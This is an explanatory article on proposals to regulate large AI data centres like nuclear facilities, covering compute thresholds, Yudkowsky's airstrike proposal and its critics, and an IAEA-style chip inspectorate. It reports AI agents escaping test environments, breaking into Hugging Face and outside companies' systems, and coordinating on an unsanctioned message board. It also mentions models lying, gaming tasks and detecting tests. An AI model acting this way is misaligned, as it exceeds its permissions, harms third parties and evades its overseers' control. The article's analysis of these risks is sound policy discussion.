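# Nuclear-style regulation of AI data centres: the proposals and their critics

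## AI data centres and the nuclear institutions taken as models

Nuclear-style regulation of AI data centres is a loose name for a set of proposals under which governments would treat the largest AI computing sites much as they treat reactors, enrichment plants or weapons programmes. Depending on the proposal, a government would license such a site, inspect it, limit what its operator may compute there, close it or, as a last resort, destroy it. Most of the proposers fear that companies will soon build AI systems nobody can control. They agree much less on the remedy, partly because "nuclear" can refer to at least four different institutions.

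### Chips, training and running

An AI data centre is a building or campus that holds thousands of AI chips, together with the power and cooling they need. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks the industry through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and, as a rule of thumb, are less than 10 km apart. An AI chip, also called a GPU or accelerator, is a processor designed for the parallel arithmetic of machine learning. To add up fleets of different chips, analysts usually convert them into "H100-equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100, which cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, one chip working flat out uses roughly a kilowatt, comparable to a microwave oven.

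Companies use the chips to train models and to run them. A model is a list of numbers called weights, with hundreds of billions or more in the largest systems. During training, a program feeds the model text or other data, measures how far the output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this for weeks or months. Engineers do not write the resulting behaviour line by line. Running a finished model, called inference, means using the weights to compute an answer to a question or task. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used roughly half its computing power in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The same chips can be used for training or inference, which complicates any inspection (see "How compliance in data centres would be checked").

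Engineers state the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The total is a product:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak the chips reach × seconds of training

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision for training. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of that peak for 60 days would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on hardware and training time, but grades that estimate as low-precision. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that an iPhone 12 would need more than 60,000 years to do the same amount of computation.

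The largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 24 times as much as GPT-4. Larger runs may well exist. Epoch's list of big models has no figure for several leading systems, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because their developers have disclosed too little.

Because an outsider can in principle count the things that determine the total, lawmakers have set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had one at 10²⁶. Belfield (2024) concedes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that rules tied to dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but writes that people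 often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. A threshold lets a regulator step in before the run begins, and it affects only the few companies that can afford training runs of that size.

Computation is only an indirect measure of danger, though. Better training methods, known as algorithmic progress, let developers reach a given capability with less computation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model that does about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights. A threshold that catches only the most capable models today will miss equally capable ones later if nobody revises it.

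### How large the sites are, and where they stand

As of November 2026, the largest AI data centre by power is the campus Amazon runs for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts its computing hardware alone at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second at about 946 MW, but it ranks first by computing capacity in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. China's sites have far less computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch estimates is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. This implies that Colossus 2 has more than a million H100-equivalents.

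All these numbers are estimates. Epoch's power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. They also go out of date quickly, because the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that Epoch expects to reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier study that covered only AI supercomputers, put the shares at about 75% and 15%.

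The location of AI chips does not show who uses them, because developers can rent computing power from cloud companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest. Five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A legislator who wants to regulate "the data centre" therefore has to decide whether to regulate the owner of the chips, the operator of the building or the tenant who trains the model.

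### Why regulators look to chips

Anyone with access to code or model weights can copy them quickly, and research ideas spread through papers and conversation. But chips have to be manufactured, and TSMC makes nearly all of the leading ones, whoever designs them, mostly at plants in Taiwan. TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and on three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). Belfield points out that this supply chain is narrower than the nuclear one. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that coordinates nuclear export controls, has 6 to 59.

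The chips also become outdated. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) that a developer trained with it. A company that could buy no new chips would therefore probably stop training frontier models within a few years, though it could keep running older models for longer.

Sites of this size are also hard to hide. Epoch's researchers, who have no legal right to enter them, find them using satellite images, building permits and the cooling equipment on the roofs. But even after an expansion in September 2026, Epoch's map covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, and its researchers say that data centres below 100 MW are harder to find. A government would have better means, such as subpoenas and intelligence agencies, but it would also face people who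 are trying to hide their data centres.

The United States has controlled chip exports to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The controls govern sales and mostly don't involve inspecting data centres, so they are a weak test of stricter schemes, but they do show that scarce and expensive chips can still be smuggled in large numbers. Belfield adds that the case for building institutions around chips would be far weaker if developers learned to spread a large training run over many small sites, or found much more efficient algorithms.

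### The risk that the proposals answer

The case for such drastic measures starts from how developers make models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a strong version of it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Training sets a model's weights automatically, and nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or adjust its weights by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers have not managed easier things, such as stopping their models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Yet many of them aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. If such a system had goals its makers did not intend, it might permanently take control from humanity, either to prevent people from building a competitor or as a side effect of pursuing something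 else, and developers would get no second attempt. The step from today's misbehaviour to that outcome is an extrapolation, and Scher and colleagues say they do not fully defend their view that developers will fail to solve the problem in time. They rely partly on expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. This is good evidence that researchers are worried, but it is a much weaker guide to the size of the danger.

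The other half of the argument explains why worried developers don't simply stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused with no enforcement elsewhere, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO who describes himself as no technologist, makes the same point in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* about companies that fear a less careful competitor and governments in Washington that assume Beijing will not hold back. Each party might prefer that everyone stop, but each expects to lose by stopping first. On this view, voluntary caution will not last, but a rule could if it bound all the competitors and each could check that the others were complying. Arms control has dealt with that problem for decades,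 which is much of why people draw nuclear comparisons.

In the summer of 2026, the argument about control gained real cases that are harder to dismiss than a thought experiment, though none was a bid for power by a superintelligence. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Daalder, the company then found evidence that more of its agents had escaped their test environments. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own logs and found that its models had attacked the live systems of outside companies unconnected with the tests on three occasions. Daalder describes this as models breaking out of a sealed environment. Both developers learned what their systems had done only afterwards.

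### Four things that "nuclear-style" can mean

People who ask for "an IAEA for AI" usually have international safeguards in mind. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states may keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament, and every other member gives them up in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that the states without weapons comply. Its inspectors compare each state's declared stocks of uranium and plutonium with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to make sure that nobody diverts material to a bomb. The agency cannot punish violations itself, but reports them to the United Nations Security Council.

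Under the national licensing system in the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build or operate a power reactor. To get one, it must first show that the design, the site and the organisation meet the safety rules. Once a plant is running, the commission keeps resident inspectors there and can order it to shut down. Regulators in several countries ask for a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe.

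The nuclear industry runs its own peer review. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they expected another accident at any plant to damage them all. The institute's teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, watch a plant's operators at work and grade the plant. The institute keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives see how their grades compare with their peers', and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

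Arms control backed by force is the harshest of the four. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed international control of all atomic energy, with punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The plan failed because, according to Daalder, it asked the only state with the bomb to give up its advantage on a promise that everyone else would do the same. Washington and Moscow later negotiated limits on their arsenals. States that feared a new nuclear power sometimes attacked its facilities. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Daalder describes the 2026 war with Iran as an effort to prevent that country from building a nuclear weapon.

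## Yudkowsky's 2023 call to shut down large GPU clusters

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called on governments to be ready to bomb a data centre, as Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. His TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, was still being quoted and misquoted in 2026. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that, according to The Decoder, has studied the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics reported that a month before the article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start the company.

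### What he asked for

Yudkowsky was answering an open letter, published the same week, that asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter would have let data centres stay open and companies keep running their existing models and training smaller ones. Yudkowsky thought this was better than nothing but did not sign. He thought researchers might need 30 years or more to make superhuman AI safe, so a six-month pause would change very little.

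Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. Governments would shut down all the large GPU clusters, the computer farms where companies refine their most powerful models, and stop the large runs already under way. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as algorithms improved. Governments and armies would not be exempt. He considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and not on text from the internet, but he was ready to drop it if it complicated the talks. States would immediately sign agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad, and they would track every GPU sold.

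Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed that "a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster", governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted them to say openly that preventing extinction by AI is a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear states would accept some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

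Yudkowsky gave no figure for the cap, but lowering it as algorithms improve could eventually extend the rule from a few giant campuses to individual chips. Suppose the cap started at 10²⁵ FLOP and algorithms became twice as efficient every year (an illustrative rate, not an estimate). After ten years the cap would have to be about 10²² FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40% of its peak could perform in about nine months.

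### The argument, and where critics part from it

The article's reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. If anyone builds an AI much smarter than humans with anything like today's methods, the most likely result is that everyone dies.
2. Learning to build one safely could take decades, and a failed first attempt would leave nobody to try again.
3. It makes no difference who builds it or where, so a ban that one capable country ignores protects no one.
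4. Developers need large clusters of chips, which governments can find, count and close.
5. A breach of the ban would be worse than a war between states, even a war with some risk of nuclear exchange.

Yudkowsky concludes that governments should ban large training runs everywhere and, if nothing else works, destroy any cluster that breaks the ban. His conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the threat of a strike would stop the cluster's builder.

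Many critics dispute the premise that everyone will die. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* called existing models "stochastic parrots" with no mind of their own, and objected that Yudkowsky would risk a war with weapons that already exist to prevent a disaster that might never happen. That description of the models seems less accurate since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026, but the inference from such incidents to extinction can still be disputed. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence and finds none in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares defend the premise at length. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the predictions of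 doom can't be falsified. They have a stake in the dispute because their own critics accuse them of endangering the world through their work.

Other reviewers of the book were less dismissive. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, one reviewer agrees with about half of it and separates three claims that are often run together: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something with that side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. A reader can accept the first and doubt the other two. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) treats the case as unproven. That verdict on the premise seems about right, though a government can act on a danger without proof of it.

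### Nuclear brinkmanship

The sharpest early criticism of the airstrike clause came from people who share much of Yudkowsky's worry. Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. Some granted that the plan might make sense for someone nearly certain of doom. But they thought doom was much less likely, with one putting it at under 20%, and considered the plan reckless at those odds.

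The size of the danger matters less here than they suggested. Count only deaths, and a policy of threatened strikes is worthwhile if

d × E > w × N

where d is the fall in the probability of extinction, E the number who would die in it, w the rise in the probability of nuclear war, and N the number who would die in that war. With 8 billion people alive and, say, 4 billion dead in a full nuclear exchange, each percentage point of extinction risk removed would justify up to two points of added war risk. Someone who puts extinction at 20% could therefore still support the policy, provided that it removed most of the danger. If the threat stops nobody, d is zero and the extra war risk buys nothing, however likely doom may be.

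The better objection is that the threat would fail. One critic imagined Xi Jinping becoming convinced of the danger and threatening to bomb Silicon Valley's data centres unless the United States dismantled OpenAI and banned AI research within six months. He put the chance of the United States complying at under 1%. American leaders would suspect a bluff and expect more ultimatums if they gave in. They would probably speed up their research and move it somewhere safer from bombs. At the deadline, China would have to back down or start a war. The critic saw no reason why a coalition would do better against a nuclear power that had refused to join. Vice made a similar point about an American or Chinese strike on the other's territory.

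Yudkowsky replied in 2023 Twitter posts that deterrence works only if each side knows what the other will do. He argued that if Britain, the United States and China believed a Russian cluster might kill their entire populations, they would have reason to destroy it even if Russia were certain to retaliate. The worst outcome, in his view, would be for Russia to assume that they would back down. This is a fair reason to announce such a policy in advance, but it doesn't show that Moscow would believe the announcement. Russian leaders who thought the danger imaginary would have some reason to doubt that other countries would risk their own cities over it.

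Critics also pointed out that governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI could instead impose sanctions, cut off a country's supply of chips, or spend trillions on safety research, each of which would reduce the danger that is supposed to justify the strike. Yudkowsky's wording also requires only that intelligence services report a cluster, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq followed reports of weapons that did not exist. A scheming AI already at large could easily start a war by planting false evidence of a cluster inside a nuclear state.

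### The danger in the controls themselves

Another critic accepts that AI may be catastrophic but argues that draconian controls can cause a catastrophe of their own. He is a specialist in computing workloads who says he played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. He argues that whoever ran a worldwide system of control over computing would hold great power, because the controls would have to be severe and computing matters so much. They might use that power to entrench themselves permanently, especially when democracies are weakening. He thinks a permanent tyranny could be worse than no future at all, and that this risk is probably much greater than the one the controls are meant to remove.

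The specialist's case depends on a difference between uranium and AI chips. Apart from bombs, the main use of uranium in large quantities is making electricity, so an inspector can monitor the fuel without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so an inspector checking for dangerous uses has to look at what people compute. The specialist spent months looking for a technical method that would identify only the dangerous uses and keep the rest private, and concluded that there was probably none. He still supports some export controls, and rules that make cloud companies identify their customers, but he objects that people who propose severe controls seldom account for the risks those controls bring.

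Yudkowsky responded to the charge of tyranny in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). In the 1940s and 1950s, he writes, some people thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building the bomb. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades without one, and ordinary people never had to obey the International Atomic Energy Agency in their daily lives. He argues that for nearly everyone, a ban on chip smuggling and secret data centres would be a small addition to the list of crimes.

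This answer is persuasive about ordinary citizens, at least while dangerous training needs thousands of chips. It is less persuasive about the people who run the approved data centres, whose power is the specialist's main worry. It would also weaken as the cap fell towards the capacity of a single chip. Yudkowsky has narrowed the proposal since 2023, when he wanted to track every GPU sold, which would include the graphics cards in gaming computers. In 2026 he wrote of gathering the very expensive specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, a brief summary of a draft treaty that MIRI had already published online (see "The draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute").

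### Whether he called for violence

Press reports differed in how closely they kept to Yudkowsky's article. DatacenterDynamics reported that he wanted the world prepared to blow up rogue data centres, which is blunt but accurate. Futurism said he wanted to shut everything down "by any means necessary", a phrase he did not use. Vice went further and claimed that he would threaten to nuke countries that continued their research, but his article contains no such threat. The Vice headline, that he preferred nuclear war to advanced AI, is easier to defend, since he did rank preventing extinction above preventing a nuclear exchange.

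The article also came up at a White House press briefing on 30 March 2023, according to the official transcript at the American Presidency Project. A reporter, identified in Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* as its own Peter Doocy, told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert from MIRI expected "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause. He asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The room laughed. Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery, then said that the government had a comprehensive process in place and cited its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights of October 2022. Nobody mentioned data centres or military force in the exchange. Fox News then asked the National Security Council for its view and had received no comment more than 24 hours later.

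In posts that spring, Yudkowsky corrected the reading that he had called for nuclear strikes. He meant that states should be willing to attack a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened to respond with nuclear ones. The risk of nuclear exchange came from that possible retaliation. He supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. The original sentence supports this reading, though a hurried reader could miss it.

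He also rejected the word "violence". All law ultimately rests on force, he wrote, and people who propose a law or treaty should admit this so that others can argue that it doesn't justify the force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that lawful force, at its best, comes from a short list of known sources under rules that people can learn, so anyone can avoid it by following the rules. People can't avoid an attack by an individual with a petrol bomb in this way.

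Yudkowsky argues that private attacks would not work. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the company, its owners would replace him, and if one developer went under, others would buy its chips. In his view, shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. The argument is strong because it follows from his premises. Someone who believes that any data centre anywhere can end the world has no reason to think that attacking one at home would help. His additional claim that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones is shakier support. One reader who had reviewed the research on protest was 80% confident that violent protests don't work but only 40% confident that they backfire, and another suspected that scholars are reluctant to publish findings in favour of violence.

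### States outside the agreement

Yudkowsky's defenders said that he had merely described an enforceable treaty. If a country stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and then openly built such weapons, they argued, the members would try diplomacy first, then economic sanctions, and use force only if both failed. Small countries would probably give in long before that. Israel's attacks on Osirak in 1981 and on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 had not led to full-scale war.

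The defence fits only part of what he wrote. A treaty binds the states that join it, and the airstrike sentence concerns a country "outside the agreement". Its government would have broken no promise. Critics added that states usually enforce treaties by withdrawing their own cooperation or by imposing sanctions, and that pacts which do provide for force against outsiders, such as NATO's, provide for it after an attack on a member. The Israeli strikes carried no treaty's authority, and neither target had nuclear weapons. (For the law and the precedents, see "Deterrence by threatened sabotage of rival data centres".)

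In 2023 Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only their signatories and that an alliance declaring its intent to strike an outsider would be doing something extraordinary. He defended the proposal as the only version that could work, because a plan that needs every country's consent fails as soon as one refuses. He did not expect governments to adopt it.

So the critics are right about what the text permits, and the dispute is over whether the danger could justify it. The answer may depend on which country outside the agreement is building the cluster. One critic imagined Uganda building one to find a cure for a disease, and foreigners with whom it had signed nothing ordering it to stop or be bombed. In 2026 Yudkowsky chose North Korea, which he credits with about 50 nuclear weapons, building an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips. The United States and China would tell it to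 shut the site down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons, and he doubts that it would respond with a nuclear attack. The theft makes this an easier case to justify than a state that had bought its chips legally and declined to join. Later in 2023 Yudkowsky also explained that he had meant a data centre that might kill everyone on Earth, which is narrower than the article's wording, "a GPU cluster".

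### The airstrike sentence in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares renewed the call for a global shutdown in their 2025 book. Supporters also cite Yudkowsky's 2023 article. When sceptics say that a company or state would hide a cluster to evade a treaty, supporters answer that few would risk it if discovery could lead to an airstrike.

The argument about violence resumed after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reported on the 20-year-old suspect under a headline that called him an "AI doomer". The campaign groups Pause AI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member of either (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also writes about the dangers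 of AI, called such violence immoral and ineffective and allowed no exceptions.

Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* three days after the attack. In it, he complains that opponents put the words "bombing datacenters" and "nuking datacenters" in his mouth. The second phrase is plainly false. The first is a fair description of an airstrike, but it leaves out who would carry it out and under what conditions, so a last resort for governments can sound like an invitation for anyone to bomb a datacenter. He says that TIME gave him one day to write the original article and that he thought he was choosing his words carefully.

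By then, data centres had been attacked in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine, as Hall (2026) describes in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three sites of the Russian internet company Yandex, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centres, not trying to stop a dangerous AI.

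In September 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that US agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres, to keep China from reaching AGI. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) misreported this call for preparation as a recommendation to strike. Stokes wanted to stop a rival from getting there first, whereas Yudkowsky had written that anyone who talked of arms races was a fool and that the ban must also bind the United States.

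## An international inspectorate modelled on the nuclear agency

In May 2023, two months after Yudkowsky's article urged governments to close the largest clusters of AI chips, OpenAI proposed inspecting them instead. In a short statement on governing superintelligence, Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. Once a project passed some threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority could inspect its systems, require audits, test them against safety standards and restrict their release. The authority would leave smaller projects alone.

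Others soon said much the same. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has held the agency up as a guiding example, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Altman still often refers to it when asked how to regulate AI, according to a Foreign Affairs essay of September 2026 that the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried in Russian.

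The early versions of the idea left many questions unanswered, including why any state would admit inspectors. Belfield concedes that nobody had offered a substantive proposal when critics attacked the idea in 2023, and his 2024 paper tries to supply one. He wrote it at the University of Cambridge and has since joined Google DeepMind, one of the companies the agency he proposes would monitor.

### Belfield's four institutions

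The first institution is a set of national rules tied to a compute threshold, which Belfield puts at 10²⁶ FLOP and expects to rise. A company planning a larger training run would have to notify its government. In later stages it would also submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might have to wait for approval. It would also have to protect its model weights from theft. Belfield wrote that no company at the time could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone foreign intelligence services. Owners of large data centres would report how their chips were being used, and auditors would check these reports. Regulators could hold back a finished model until independent tests showed it was acceptably safe. A company that refused to cooperate could not buy chips in large numbers.

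An International AI Agency would align these national rules and check that states were applying them. Like the IAEA, it would write standards, monitor compliance and help its members share the benefits of the technology. Under its statute, the IAEA must both promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and guard against its military use, and Belfield wants the same double mandate for AI. His agency would promote the development of frontier models, which Yudkowsky wants to stop.

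He expects the agency to grow slowly out of cooperation between government institutes that test AI models. It would start by comparing what companies publish with what independent testers find, then try remote monitoring, and only later send people into data centres. Inspectors might open a few randomly chosen racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment, without looking at the company's code. The IAEA also started small, with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Its members did not agree on a model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

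The Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency some leverage, because its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Governments would first set up a registry of chips, which Belfield thinks could begin with reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be held responsible. Later chips might contain hardware that confirms their location or stops them from working without permission (see "How compliance in data centres would be checked"). Belfield estimates that the agreement would cover only about one in 400,000 computer chips, so it would barely affect the ordinary electronics trade.

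Belfield's fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would carry out the largest training runs together. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the United States makes most of the decisions, though he admits that the programme became notorious for delays and overspending. If the project went well, chipmakers might eventually sell their newest chips only to it for a time. In his own judgement, the project ranks above both private companies and a purely American project on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

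### Access in exchange for inspection

Take a state with money for data centres but no regulator for frontier AI, such as the United Arab Emirates, which Belfield names as a possible objector. Under the complete scheme, the exchange would work as follows:

1. The state passes rules for large training runs and registers its chips.
2. The agency checks the rules, the registry and eventually the data centres.
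3. If the agency finds the state compliant, exporters may sell it advanced chips.
4. The chips become outdated within a few years, so the state has to remain compliant to buy the next generation.
5. If it stops complying, exporters cut off new sales until it complies again.

This follows Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply.

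| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Belfield's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What a member gets | Civilian nuclear technology | Advanced AI chips |
| What it gives up | Nuclear weapons | Large training runs without oversight |
| What inspectors track | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips and how companies use them |
| What exporters can withhold | Nuclear material and equipment | Large shipments of new chips |
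| Who may keep the dangerous technology | Five states that tested a bomb before 1967 | Any state that complies |

The two exchanges differ most in what a member gives up. A state can renounce the bomb and keep its power stations. Inspectors can usually tell whether it is pursuing weapons or power, because most power reactors burn uranium enriched to about 5% and a bomb needs around 90%. With frontier AI, the same model is both the benefit and the danger. Inspectors can account for every chip and still not know whether the model being trained on them is safe. Judging that requires risk assessments and tests, and experts disagree about how far to trust them.

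Belfield expects testing to settle some of the disagreement over how dangerous AI is. He argues that governments need not agree in advance, because independent tests can show whether a model helps people build biological weapons or break into computers. This seems right for dangers that a test can safely reproduce. It would be harder to test whether a future system will try to escape human control, especially if the system can detect that it is being tested.

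Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive agency in 2023. Belfield says it would certify whole countries instead of monitoring companies and data centres itself, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities. Governments might accept this more easily, but the agency would depend on each government to police its own companies.

### Can chips stand in for uranium?

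Nuclear comparisons are common in academic work as well as in politics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from the nuclear field. The Foreign Affairs essay argues that the comparison hides how much harder AI would be to govern. Its first reason is that inspectors can trace nuclear material much more easily than the components of an AI system. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on the essay, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models.

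Belfield accepts this about a finished model but not about making one. Making a model takes so many scarce chips that he compares it to enriching uranium in centrifuges, and in this analogy the chips, not the models, correspond to fissile material.

The comparison is closer than it may sound, because nuclear safeguards are largely bookkeeping. For each facility, the IAEA works out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

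and investigates if the result is too large to be measurement error. It treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. A chip registry could use the same equation, and chips are easier to count than powders and liquids in pipes.

About 32,000 missing H100s would be enough for a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, assuming each chip ran at 40% of its peak and so performed about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 is equivalent to about 20 times that many H100s. The smuggled chips did not necessarily go to one buyer, and no international inspectorate was looking for them. Still, the estimate weakens Belfield's 2024 claim that smuggling was relatively insignificant.

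Algorithmic progress would also reduce the number of chips that matters, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year. If training became twice as efficient every year (again an illustrative rate), about 4,000 H100s could do the same job after three years, and the registry would have to become eight times as strict to give the same protection.

Another difficulty is controlling the models that already exist. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article in War on the Rocks, the nuclear politics scholar Gibbons (2026) compares AI with weapons instead of with uranium. She draws on the American military's idea of "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Armies guard their warheads, while AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. Her example is the Hugging Face break-in of July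 2026. OpenAI's agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Inspectors counting the chips in OpenAI's data centres would not have detected this.

Belfield's wider scheme covers some of this through its rules on security and release. For the joint project, he imagines licensed organisations receiving copies of a trained model under monitoring, much as power stations receive low-enriched fuel. Unlike fuel, however, a model can be duplicated, and inspectors cannot get the weights back if thieves copy them or a developer publishes them. Running one copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Chips are therefore a fairly good substitute for uranium in controlling who makes the newest models, but a poor one in containing models that already exist.

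Some people who want AI treated like nuclear technology don't base their case on chips. Daalder says that the barriers to building nuclear weapons are enormous and visible, while those around advanced AI are falling by the month, a view closer to the critics' than to Belfield's. He cites the IAEA's inspections as a precedent, but the main lesson he draws from nuclear history is that governments should own the dangerous technology. He suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, though he admits this sounds outlandish.

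### Private companies and many uses

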